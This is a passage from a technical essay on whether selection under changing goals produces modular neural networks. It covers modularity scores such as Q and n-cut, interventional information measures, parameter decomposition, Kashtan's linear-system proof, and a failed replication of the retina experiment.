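Filan objected to the idea of information at a distance with the example of a house that has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Which information is relevant far away then depends on where one stands. Wentworth agreed that different directions can yield different abstractions, and said that another version of the theory handles this by tying each abstraction to the region that shares the information. This keeps the mathematics intact, but it weakens the inference to a single list of sub-problems, since two systems in different places could face different ones.

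Wentworth also told AXRP that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge on these abstractions. He agreed that optimal behaviour alone would not make a system use them, a point the rotated network illustrates.

The matching conjecture would have a further gap even if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is about which summaries are useful, but the conjecture needs the things they summarise to vary separately. Temperature and terrain may both be natural abstractions, but mountains tend to be colder and steeper than valleys. If a lineage moved back and forth between mountains and valleys, temperature and terrain would change together, and that variation would not select for putting heat regulation and movement in separate parts.

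## What counts as modular internal structure

Defining a family of goals that changes one part at a time covers only half of the matching conjecture. The other half is about the system, and it needs an exact definition of what it means for a network to divide into parts. The evolutionary simulations used the Q score, which comes from the study of networks in general, including those of friends, web pages and neurons.

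### Two scores from graph theory

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the Q score in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004) as a way to judge a proposed division of a network into groups:

Q = Σₖ [ Eₖ/E − (dₖ/2E)² ]

E is the number of connections in the network, Eₖ is the number inside group k, and dₖ is the number of connection ends at the nodes of group k. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if the connections were rewired at random while each node kept the same number of them, since each end would then land in group k with probability dₖ/2E. The modularity of a network is the highest Q over all ways of dividing it into groups.

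Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The network has 7 connections, and each triangle has 3 of them inside it and 7 connection ends (two nodes with two connections and one with three). So

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes into one group gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the score does not reward the trivial division.

A value of 0.36 looks low for such an obvious case, but two groups cannot score much higher. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* gives the limit for a perfectly modular network with n modules of equal size as 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. Kashtan and Alon therefore normalised the score:

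Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average score of randomly rewired networks in which each node keeps its number of connections, and Q_max is the highest score that any network with those numbers can reach. A network no more modular than chance gets 0, and one as modular as possible gets 1. The two triangles get 1 because no other wiring of six nodes with those numbers of connections scores higher.

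Research on trained neural networks often uses a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut. For each group, divide the total strength of the connections leaving the group by the total strength of all connection ends at its nodes. The n-cut is the sum of these ratios, and a lower n-cut means a more modular network. For the two triangles, it is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) treats each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. He judges whether a network's n-cut is low by comparing it with the n-cuts of copies whose weights he has shuffled within each layer.

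The n-cut only works for comparing divisions into the same number of groups, because a single group always scores a perfect 0. If we connect any two cards in a deck that share a suit or a rank, the deck divides naturally into four suits and also into thirteen ranks. But the n-cut is 0.8 for the suits, 10.4 for the ranks, and only 0.27 for two halves made by pairing the suits. A 2022 project that Wentworth mentored suggested calling a number of groups natural if exactly one division into that many groups has the lowest n-cut. For the deck, four is natural because the suits are the only best division into four groups, but two is not, because there are three equally good ways to pair the suits. This test is hard to apply to weighted connections, where exact ties almost never occur.

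The number of groups chosen affects results on real networks too. When Filan divided small networks trained on images into 4, 7 or 10 groups, most of them had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but none did when he divided them into 2. This makes it awkward to test the conjecture on a goal like the retina task, which has two sub-problems.

### Good scores for bad divisions

Q compares a single division with chance, but the search tries a vast number of divisions and keeps the best. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, calls this data dredging. He generated random networks with 1,000 nodes and five connections at each node. A division chosen at random scored close to zero, but the best division scored much higher and showed 15 seemingly clear groups. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that Q values of 0.3 to 0.4 usually go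 with well-defined groups, but that the maximum Q tends to grow with the size of the network and can be very high in random networks.

Kashtan and Alon's normalisation deals with part of this by subtracting the score of random networks. But it corrects only the score, and the groups may still be due to chance. Peixoto adds that very different divisions of the same network often have nearly the same Q. These problems matter more for the matching conjecture than for most uses of the score, because the conjecture is about which parts a system has.

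Maximising Q also misses small groups. Suppose ten triangles form a ring, with one edge between each triangle and the next, for 40 connections in all. Treating each triangle as a group gives Q = 3/4 − 1/10 = 0.65. Merging neighbouring triangles into five pairs gives 7/8 − 1/5 = 0.675, so the division with the highest Q doesn't keep all the triangles separate. Maximising Q can't find more than √(2E) groups in a connected network with E connections. Whether a small detector counts as a module therefore depends on how large the rest of the network is.

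The opposite error also occurs. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* (Kehagias and Pitsoulis, 2012) proves that in some networks the natural division scores lower than another division that has almost nothing in common with it. Its networks consist of separate chains of different lengths. For example, if a network consists of two unconnected chains, one of 3 nodes and one of 101, dividing it into those chains gives a Q of only 0.04. Cutting the 104 nodes into eight stretches of 13 gives 0.81, even though one stretch then contains the short chain and a piece of the long one. The second term of the formula favours groups of equal size, but there is no reason why the sub-problems of a goal should need equal numbers of neurons.

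### What the wiring leaves out

These problems affect any network. Neural networks have others, because a graph of weights is not a description of what the network computes.

A graph score includes a unit's connections at full strength even if the unit never switches on. For example, if a unit passes on a signal only when its input exceeds 10, and its input never exceeds 8, its connections do nothing. The score can't account for this because the graph does not contain the thresholds (called biases in neural networks). The earlier retina networks for "L and R" and "L or R", which differ only in one threshold, therefore have identical graphs.

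Weights can also cancel. If one group sends a signal to a unit in another group along two strong connections with equal and opposite weights, the unit gets no net input from them, but the graph shows two strong links between the groups.

Rescaling is a subtler problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10, including its bias, and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If the unit has one incoming connection of strength 1 from its own group, one outgoing connection of strength 1 to its own group and another to a different group, the connection between groups makes up a third of the unit's total connection strength before the rescaling and about 1% after it. When Filan trained networks to have a low n-cut, the training could lower the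 score by rescaling alone. He prevented this by resetting the weights into each hidden unit to a fixed overall size after every training step.

Recoding alone has its largest effect on Q and n-cut in the linear example. The modular network for copying two numbers consists of two separate chains, so its Q is 0.5, the highest value that two modules allow, and its n-cut is 0. After recoding by rotation, both hidden units connect equally to every input and output, so no division of the network has a Q above 0, and its n-cut for two groups is 1.

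One response is to keep the graph but test whether the groups do anything. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposes two tests. The first measures importance, which is how crucial a group of neurons is to the network's performance, for instance by removing the group and comparing the damage with that from removing random neurons. The second measures coherence, which is how consistently the neurons of a group respond to the same features of the input. These tests can reject a meaningless group, but the graph still determines which groups are tested.

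### Measuring the information that parts exchange

In July 2022 the AI Safety Camp team proposed measuring communication instead of starting from the wiring. They argued that this is the right thing to measure if a module is a part that communicates more within itself than with the rest. The obvious measure is mutual information, the number of bits that two quantities share. Suppose a unit registers only whether a signal is above zero. It receives one bit per input if the signal is above zero for half the inputs, but only about 0.47 bits if the signal is above zero for nine inputs in ten. The precision of the incoming number makes no difference.

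Mutual information fails as a measure of modularity when two parts have a common cause. For example, a network might count the ducks in an image along one track and the shadows along another, with no connection between the tracks. If ducks cause many of the shadows, the two tracks will still share information. If half the images contain a duck, and a shadow is present in 90% of images with a duck and 10% of images without one, then the presence of a duck and the presence of a shadow share about 0.53 bits.

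The natural repair, subtracting whatever both parts share with the input, removes too much. Suppose the input is 345,789. Unit B divides it by three and gets 115,263, and unit C adds B's answer to the original number and gets 461,052. The subtraction leaves zero even though C uses B's answer, because the input fixes both values, so everything they share with each other they also share with the input. The same is true of any two parts of an ordinary network, since each is a deterministic function of the input.

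The team's solution was to intervene. One first runs the network on the training data and records how often B takes each value. Then one runs it again, but sets B to values drawn from that record without regard to the current input, and watches how C responds. If B's output becomes 200,000 when the input is still 345,789, C's answer becomes 545,789, which shows that C depends on B. Setting the duck count to a random value doesn't affect the shadow count at all. The proposed measure is

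I = Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ]

where "do(B = b)" means that the experimenter has set B to b, instead of merely observing that value.

This deals with several of the earlier problems. A unit that never switches on transmits nothing, the thresholds affect the result, and signals from the same part that cancel before they reach C do not count. Recoding the signals inside a part makes no difference, because mutual information depends only on which states one can tell apart.

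However, the formula fails on the division example if P(c) is how often C takes the value c in the ordinary run. With inputs divisible by three, C normally produces only multiples of four, but setting B independently makes it produce other numbers, for which P(c) is zero and the logarithm is infinite. Taking P(c) from the runs with interventions corrects this. The interventions also create combinations of signals that never arise in training, and the network's response to those may reveal little about how it normally works.

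The team was most uncertain about this choice of which values to give B and how often. They had no proof that the measure is right and had checked it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. They also did not know how to apply it to parts that span several layers and exchange information in both directions.

Measuring the exchange between two parts does not yet give a score for a whole network. The team's rough plan was to measure the exchange for every possible division of the network into two parts and treat the division with the least exchange as the two modules. The score would be the average exchange over all divisions divided by that minimum. If a network consists of two completely separate tracks, the minimum is zero, so the score is not finite. Sixty-four neurons can be divided into two parts in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways, so in practice one would have to sample divisions. Very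 small parts exchange little because they are small, and the team left open how to allow for that and how to choose the number of modules.

### Parts that are not groups of neurons

The team also came to doubt that neurons are the right units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that a network's functional parts may not be groups of neurons. A module could instead be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of possible activity patterns.

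In the rotated network, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals x₁ and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 equals x₂. If subspaces can be modules, the rotated network has the same two modules as the modular one. This definition no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, but for linear networks it supports only the weak conclusion that some recoding of the system is modular.

A more developed alternative divides up the parameters. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. They want as few components as possible to be necessary on any one input, and each component to be as simple as possible, which roughly means that it involves few layers and few directions. On their account, even if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons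 and several layers, a single component holds that fact. Removing that component should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

The method trains the components on all three requirements at once. In three toy networks whose mechanisms were known, it recovered those mechanisms with a small error. One of the networks computes more functions than it has neurons, so its neurons could not be divided into separate groups with one for each function.

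The original method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that requires less computation and is more robust. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version uses smaller pieces and learns which ones matter for each input, instead of selecting a fixed number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a language model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

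That version also has a stricter test. The network must keep its behaviour after the removal of any combination of the unneeded pieces, including the most damaging combination. This matters because two pieces that cancel each other look unneeded when removed together, and only removing one without the other reveals that the division is artificial.

How this definition divides the two small linear networks depends on their inputs. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero on many inputs, the weights that carry x₁ are unnecessary whenever x₁ is zero, and likewise for x₂, so the criteria pick out the same two parts in both networks, rotated or not. If both numbers are always nonzero, every part is necessary on every input, and the criteria no longer favour x₁ and x₂ over their sum and difference.

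So the parts again depend on a pattern of variation, as they did with the goals that combine x and y, but here the inputs vary instead of the goals. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and write that networks without this property could not be called modular. This notion is narrower than the conjecture needs, because two parts that the network uses on every input could still correspond to sub-problems that change separately from goal to goal, and an evolving population would benefit from keeping them separate.

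### Different measures, different modules

The choice of measure matters because different measures can pick out different parts of the same network. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They then grouped the units of each layer by maximising Q, using each of eight measures of similarity between units in place of the weights. Four "upstream" measures were based on how the units respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures on how the units affect the output. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed about which units belong together, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. Some of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't be a result of training.

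The retina task suggests why this happens. The L and R detectors take input from different pixels, so an upstream measure will separate them, at least if the two objects appear independently. One of the downstream measures follows a definition by the engineer Hod Lipson, under which a part is less modular the more its effect on the system's function depends on what is outside it. For "L and R", this measure links the two detectors closely, because the effect of the L detector depends entirely on the R detector. If there is no right object, detecting a left one doesn't change the answer. Neither result is wrong, but the matching conjecture is plainly about upstream modularity here, and few statements of it mention the difference.

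A high Q score also doesn't necessarily mean that a network divides its work well between modules. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, raised Q more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to spread functions over many units and so lower Q. Q rose because units within a group became near-copies of one another, which makes the groups easier to find without dividing the work any better. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks directly to form clusters that interact little. The resulting clusters were no more specialised by task, although the networks' circuits did become smaller.

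The 2022 team had the same problem in their own work. On the same network, a score based on the size of the weights and a score based on how strongly units affect each other could differ, with one showing statistically significant modularity and the other showing none. The n-cut research had found trained networks to be more modular than chance, but the team reported that Filan told them this result disappeared when he and his colleagues repeated the experiments with a different measure. His remark is second-hand and has no published details, so it does not overturn the original results, but it does show that whether trained networks count as "somewhat modular" depends on the score used.

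### What a theorem needs from a measure

Above all, a theorem needs a measure that stays the same under every harmless recoding of a system and changes under the others, but it is hard to say which recodings are harmless. If the measure ignores all of them, it can't distinguish the rotated network from the modular one. If it ignores none, multiplying one unit's inputs by 10 can turn a modular network into a non-modular one. A reasonable compromise for ReLU networks is to ignore reordering and rescaling of the units in a layer, which never affect what the network computes, but not rotations in general. Linear networks allow no such compromise, so a theorem about them has to get its preferred axes from one of the extra premises discussed earlier, such as a penalty on connections.

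A measure must also return the parts, not just a number, because the conjecture is that the parts match the sub-problems. It must find those parts without using the sub-problems, or the match would be true by construction. Q meets both conditions but not the one about rescaling, unless one first fixes the size of each unit's incoming weights, as Filan did. The interventional measure meets all three in principle, but it has no settled formula yet and has not been tested on a network whose parts are known.

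## Linear systems, where the claim has been proved

Most difficulties in measuring modularity disappear when the system is a single matrix. There is no hidden layer to recode, so the system's behaviour determines every entry, and any modules are visible as blocks of nonzero entries. Kashtan and colleagues proved a version of the matching conjecture for such systems.

### The model

The system is an N × N matrix A, which turns an input v, a list of N numbers, into an output u = Av. The input might be the amounts of N nutrients around a cell, and the output the activity of the genes that use them. A goal consists of k inputs, each with a required output. Because k is smaller than N, infinitely many matrices meet any single goal. A matrix is modular if it is block-diagonal, so that each output depends only on the inputs in its own group.

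Fitness rewards correct outputs and slightly penalises large entries:

F(A) = F₀ − (sum of squared errors on the goal) − ε × (sum of squared entries of A)

F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The last term represents the burden of making the circuit's parts, and ε is small because getting the output right matters more to a cell than saving on parts. The model has a single matrix instead of a population, and each entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of F, so that F increases. Kashtan and colleagues report similar results from genetic algorithms.

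### A two-by-two case

Suppose the goal is always to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Then each row of A must add up to 1, so a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 1. The identity matrix, which is modular, meets this goal, and its squared entries sum to 2. The matrix with ½ in every place also meets it, and its squared entries sum to only 1. The penalty on squared entries is smaller when a given total is spread over many small entries, so selection ends at the matrix of halves, in which each output draws equally on both inputs. (For any positive ε the entries are 1/(2 + ε), slightly below ½.)

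Now let the goal alternate between turning (1, 1) into (1, 1) and turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). A first row that meets both goals must satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, so it is (1, 0). By the same reasoning, the second row is (0, 1). The identity matrix is therefore the only one that meets both goals, and it is modular.

The system gets there one goal at a time. Each goal's solutions for the first row form a line in the plane of a₁₁ and a₁₂, and the row moves straight towards the line for the current goal. Starting from (0, 0), it goes to (½, ½) under one goal and then, under the other, to (1, 0), where the lines cross. It stays there because only the small penalty reduces the response to the absent goal, and it does so slowly. With ε = 0.001 and ten units of time on each goal, that response shrinks by about 2% before the goal returns, while the error on the current goal falls almost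 to zero.

If the goals stop alternating, the system drifts from the identity matrix back to the matrix of halves over a time of about 1/ε. Something similar happens if one goal's share of the time is close to ε, but the result holds for any other division. (The paper gives this share as 1/ε, which must be a slip, since a share cannot exceed 1.) For example, with ε = 0.01 and fast switching, a system that spends 1% of its time on the second goal ends with 0.83 on the diagonal and 0.16 off it.

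### What the proof establishes

The general result covers matrices of any size, under these assumptions:

- One block-diagonal matrix M meets every goal in the sequence.
- The goals' inputs together cover the whole input space, so that any input is a weighted sum of them. With g goals of k inputs each, this requires gk ≥ N.
- The goals switch so quickly that the system responds to their average fitness.
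- The cost ε is vanishingly small.

Under these conditions the fittest matrix is M, and hill-climbing reaches it at a speed that does not depend on ε. Under any one of the goals alone, the fittest matrix gives the same outputs as M on that goal's inputs and zero output in every direction at right angles to them, which generally removes the block structure. Kashtan and colleagues give an example with three inputs in which the first output should copy the first input, so the modular first row is (1, 0, 0). Under one fixed goal, the best first row is about (0.25, −0.25, −0.35), and the squared entries of the whole matrix sum to about 3.7, compared with 5 for the modular matrix.

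If A and M both meet all the goals, then A − M maps every goal input to zero. Those inputs span the whole space, so A − M maps every input to zero, and A = M. This core part of the proof doesn't use the fact that M is block-diagonal.

The model also explains the speedup that Kashtan found in simulations. Under the fixed goal (1, 1) → (1, 1), the error shrinks at a rate of about 4, but the system moves along the line of solutions at a rate of only 2ε. With ε = 0.001, it gets close to the line in less than one unit of time but takes about 500 to settle at the halves. Under alternating goals, each goal supplies a steep slope in the direction where the other is flat, and both rates are of order 1. Kashtan and colleagues define the speedup as the ratio of the two convergence times, so it is larger for what they call harder goals, those with a smaller ε.

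I think this explains less than it seems to. The slow phase under a fixed goal happens after the system has met the goal, and it gains only about ε in fitness. In the circuit simulations, the speedup was in the number of generations a random population needed to solve the goal. Those populations got stuck on plateaus below the solution, which the linear model lacks. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks a complex landscape with many local peaks.

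### Where the modularity comes from

The assumption that one modular matrix meets every goal matters, as a small change to the example shows. If (1, 1) → (1, 1) alternates with (1, −1) → (1, 0), each goal is modular by the paper's definition, because a diagonal matrix meets it. The identity meets the first goal, and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) meets the second. However, the only matrix that meets both has rows (1, 0) and (½, ½), so its second output is the average of the two inputs.

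| Goals | Fittest matrix, by rows | Modular? | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → (1, 1) only | (½, ½), (½, ½) | no | 1 |
| (1, −1) → (1, −1) only | (½, −½), (−½, ½) | no | 1 |
| Alternating (1, 1) → (1, 1) and (1, −1) → (1, −1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | 2 |
| Alternating (1, 1) → (1, 1) and (1, −1) → (1, 0) | (1, 0), (½, ½) | no | 1.5 |

The system reaches the non-modular matrix as quickly as it reached the identity, because the rates of convergence depend only on the inputs, which are the same for both pairs of goals. Kashtan and colleagues themselves mention that if varying goals share a non-modular solution, evolution rapidly finds it.

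The goals determine the matrix because together they cover the inputs, and the matrix is modular because the experimenters chose goals with a modular joint solution. "Selection yields modular systems" could mean any of five claims. The theorem assumes the weakest, that a modular solution exists, and coverage then implies the strongest, that every system meeting all the goals is modular.

Assuming a joint solution still restricts the choice of goals. Two goals chosen at random usually have no joint solution once there are three or more inputs and each goal has N − 1 pairs, because each row of A must then satisfy 2(N − 1) equations with only N unknowns. The system then ends up between the two sets of solutions and does poorly on both goals, which Kashtan and colleagues call confusion. Goals are compatible if they share any matrix as a solution, whether or not it is modular.

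### What switching adds

The proof averages fitness over the switching goals, which gives the fitness of a system that faces all the goals at once. In the limit that the theorem covers, training on all the goals together therefore produces the same matrix as switching between them. The useful comparison is between one goal and several, whether the system faces them in turn or together.

Slower switching leads to the same result by a different mechanism. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyses linear models that learn one task after another, with no cost term and no effort to retain earlier tasks. Each new task moves the model to the nearest point in that task's set of solutions. If some model solves every task, these moves bring the system closer to the smallest such model. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*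 (2025) studies the same kind of learning, also assumes that a joint solution exists, and uses the distance to it to bound the remaining error. Neither result requires the tasks to have modules.

The system needs more switches when the inputs are more similar. In the two-by-two case the two lines cross at right angles, so two moves are enough. If the system must instead copy (1, 1) and (1, 0.8) in turn, the identity is still the only joint solution, but the lines are nearly parallel. Each switch then brings the row only about 0.6% closer to the solution, so halving the distance takes about 113 switches.

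Training on both at once also has trouble with these goals. With ε = 0.01, the fittest matrix has rows (0.71, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.64), which is far from modular. So in practice the goals have to cover the inputs well relative to the size of the cost, not merely cover them.

Switching does make a difference when the goals' modular solutions differ slightly. Kashtan and colleagues give an example with three inputs, where one goal requires the first output to equal the first input and the other requires it to be 1.1 times that input. They describe the system as moving between two modular matrices each time the goal changes. If the system adapts fully to each goal, its first row actually alternates between about (1.04, −0.02, 0.01) and (1.06, −0.01, −0.02). Both rows are nearly modular and meet their goals exactly. Training on both goals at once gives about (1.05, −0.02, −0.02), which misses the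 required outputs by up to 3%. In this example, switching makes the system more accurate but not noticeably more modular.

When goals conflict, as the two retina tasks do, no single system can satisfy both, and training on their average can't replace switching between them. Kashtan and colleagues treat this as a difference between linear and nonlinear systems, but a linear system has the same problem if it must turn (1, 1) into (1, 1) at one time and into (2, 1) at another. The theorem does not cover such cases, and any argument about them has to account for how the system adapts after each switch.

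### What breaks with a hidden layer

Now let the input pass through two matrices in turn, so that the output is A(Bv). The goals (1, 1) → (1, 1) and (1, −1) → (1, −1) still cover the inputs, so the product AB must be the identity. This determines the system's overall behaviour but not A and B separately, because B can be any invertible matrix as long as A is its inverse. The network rotated by 45 degrees is one example. Adding more goals with the same joint solution wouldn't narrow the choice, since the product is already fixed.

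The penalty narrows the choice of network but does not single out the modular one. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) studies networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. It notes that among pairs of matrices whose product is the identity, those with the smallest total of squared entries are exactly the orthogonal ones, which only rotate or reflect the input. With two inputs, the penalty therefore leaves one angle and a possible reflection to choose, instead of four numbers. The modular network and every rotated version of it have the same minimum penalty.

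The result about learning tasks in sequence extends to deeper networks. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, a class that includes the two-layer linear network. If some setting of the weights solves all the tasks, and the penalty on moving away from the previous task's weights is very weak, then learning the tasks in sequence again approaches a series of moves to the nearest solution. But the solution is no longer unique, so reaching one that solves all the tasks implies little about the network's internal structure.

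### Mutations that multiply

Friedlander and colleagues studied this two-matrix system with the whole product AB as the goal, so the goal specified the behaviour on every input. The way mutations changed the matrix entries determined the internal structure.

They explain the effect with a system of two numbers, x and y, whose only goal is x + y = 1. This is the same line the first row had to reach under the fixed goal (1, 1) → (1, 1), but without a cost on large entries. If each mutation adds a random number, the population reaches the line and then spreads along it without concentrating at any point. If each mutation multiplies by a random number, the population gathers near (1, 0) or (0, 1), because an entry near zero usually stays small when multiplied and so moves away from zero very slowly.

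In their main version, multiplication is also biased towards smaller values, because a factor of 0.5 is as likely as a factor of 1.5, but undoing a halving takes a factor of 2, which is rarer. Factors without this bias gave the same result. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is the more realistic rule for biology. Mutations change the binding energy between molecules roughly additively, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

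In the two-number system, the fixed goal would leave each row of the two-by-two matrix near (1, 0) or (0, 1), with nothing to determine which. Only one of the four possible matrices is the identity, and in two of the others both outputs depend on the same input. Multiplying mutations make the matrix sparse, meaning that most entries are close to zero, but a second goal is needed to determine which entries those are.

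In the two-matrix system, the goal supplies that information. If the required product is block-diagonal, multiplying mutations give two matrices with the same blocks, and a nearly diagonal goal gives nearly diagonal matrices. If the required product has no zeros, the matrices become sparse without becoming modular. For D inputs and a product of full rank, the two matrices can have at most D² − D zeros between them, which is 6 of the 18 entries when D = 3. The simulated populations reached this number, but the zeros were in different places in different runs. Sometimes both matrices were triangular, and sometimes one was diagonal and the other full.

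Friedlander and colleagues proved the limit on the number of zeros and solved the two-number system mathematically for a very large population with tiny, frequent mutations. The evidence that evolution reaches modular matrices in the two-matrix system comes from simulations, in which populations often stalled at a poor solution with large entries in the wrong places. To escape, one entry had to grow while another shrank, which temporarily made the matrices less modular. This helps explain why the result required selection that was not too strict.

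Adding random numbers also gives sparse matrices in one case, when no entry may be negative. For the identity goal, this restriction is enough to force modularity on its own. The top-right entry of AB, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, must be zero, and since neither term can be negative, both must be zero. The same holds for the bottom-left entry, and the only pairs of matrices that satisfy all the conditions are diagonal, up to a reordering of the hidden units. The argument does not apply to the rotated network, where a positive and a negative contribution cancel. Friedlander and colleagues expect most biological systems to have entries of both signs, since some interactions activate and others inhibit. The weights of ordinary neural networks also take both signs.

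## Does modular structure win because it adapts faster?

No single network can satisfy both retina goals, so a population that alternates between them has to change after every switch. The theorem about linear systems does not cover that case. In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team suggested why such a population should become modular. Their argument, which they offered as an intuition and not as a proof, has four premises:

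- The goals change in a modular way.
- After such a change, a modular network has to adjust only one module, whereas a typical entangled network has to adjust almost all its parameters.
- A search takes longer the more parameters it has to adjust.
- Selection favours networks that adapt quickly.

We can grant the claim about goals for now. The other three depend heavily on how the search works.

### Changing one module

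The team's definition of a modular change guarantees that some pair of good networks differs in only one module. They reasoned that if that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions to explore. This assumes that the search changes only the right module, which neither evolution nor gradient descent does automatically.

Modularity can help evolution by reducing the number of changes that must happen together. In a network with 100 connections, a random mutation hits one particular connection about once in 100 tries. If two particular connections must change, and neither change helps without the other, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Mutations still fall on all modules alike, so if the module that needs to change has 10 of the 100 connections, about nine mutations in ten land elsewhere.

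Gradient descent changes every parameter that could reduce the loss, whichever module it belongs to. Suppose two connections in a row give the output w₂ × w₁ × x. Both weights start at 1, and the goal changes from copying x to doubling it. Raising w₂ to 2 would be enough, but the two weights have equal gradients, so gradient descent with small steps raises both to √2, about 1.41. If w₁ stands for a detector that every goal needs, the switch has changed the detector as much as the part that was supposed to change.

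Unequal learning speeds reduce the problem. If w₂ learns ten times as fast as w₁, then w₁ ends near 1.11 and w₂ near 1.81. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) trained a linear network whose weights pass through adjustable gates. Gradient descent adjusted the weights and the gates, but the gates learned faster, could not go negative and had limited activity. The weights formed modules for the tasks or sub-tasks the network was trained on, and the gates switched between the modules. Switching became faster with more training and with longer blocks of the same task. This is good evidence that gradient descent can form modules when tasks alternate, but the designers built in the gates, and an ordinary network would have to develop its own.

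### How search time grows

The team also guessed how gradient descent's running time grows with the number of parameters, D. Near a minimum, the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, and the time depends on the bowl's condition number, the ratio of its steepest curvature to its flattest. Based on general results about random matrices, they suspected that this ratio grows at a rate between √D and D, and they asked readers for advice. If they are right, searching a tenth as many parameters would be about 3 to 10 times faster. They expected a larger saving far from a minimum, where the search can get stuck, and thought evolutionary algorithms might scale differently.

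However, the condition number depends on the bowl's shape, not directly on the number of parameters. If the loss is the sum of 1,000 squared parameters, gradient descent with the best step size reaches the minimum in one step. With only two parameters, the loss may fall by just 0.4% per step if it curves 1,000 times as steeply in one direction as in the other. This is why the earlier linear system that had to copy (1, 1) and (1, 0.8) was slow, although each of its rows had just two entries. Random matrices are a poor guide here because the task determines a network's curvatures.

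Experiments give the premise some support. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learned to turn two numbers into their squares, but the second number was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, learning the second square took at least twice as long as learning the first. Splitting the network into two parts with no connections between them sped up training. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) compared modular and equivalent non-modular recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on a memory task that grew harder in stages. The modular network trained faster and generalised better. It still performed well when the connections inside its modules were fixed and only those between them were trained.

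In both experiments, the researchers chose the modules in advance. The results show that a suitable division can speed up learning, but a selection theorem must also show that the search finds that division. *Physics of Skill Learning* notes that deciding how to partition a network is hard in practice.

### What rewards speed

Selection favors fast adaptation only if slow adapters are at a disadvantage. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that the ability to adapt is beneficial only in the long term, so selection for it is indirect and may be too weak to explain how modular living things are. This selection also cannot begin until a population has enough modularity to affect the speed of adaptation.

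*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a case where adapting faster is clearly an advantage. Its simulated populations live in different places, each with its own combination of shared subgoals. While every local population survived, the networks became highly optimal and non-modular. When local populations occasionally died out, modular networks evolved because they adapted rapidly to the empty places, mainly by recombining modules from neighbouring populations.

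Fast evolution under varying goals does not by itself show that modules caused the speed. Kashtan, Noor and Alon, in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), suggest that the changes push populations away from local fitness maxima, solutions that every small change makes worse. That could help a non-modular population too. The effect also varies. In the 105 simulated set-ups reported in *The variability of evolvability*, whether a changing environment raised or lowered the fitness populations reached depended on which two environments alternated.

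The premise is harder to defend for gradient descent. Training usually involves one network, so there are no slower-adapting networks to eliminate, and nothing in the update rule favors networks that are easy to change later. Repeated switching between goals can still have a similar effect. If each switch moves the network to the nearest solution of the new goal, and if each goal's solutions form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the network approaches the pair of solutions, one for each goal, that lie closest together. This argument is only suggestive, because the solutions of a real network do not form a convex set. The closest pair of solutions also need not be modular.

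### The failed replication

The AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the 2005 retina result before developing the theory further. They evolved small neural networks on the same task, with and without switching goals, and got non-modular networks in both conditions. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not change the result.

The replication was not exact. The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon had, and skipped the logic circuits, the other half of the 2005 paper, because the neural networks were easier to implement. They argued that a general effect should not depend on small details of the set-up, and planned a closer replication. In a later list of proposed experiments, they asked someone to test the logic circuits and mentioned that Kashtan still had the original code and would share it.

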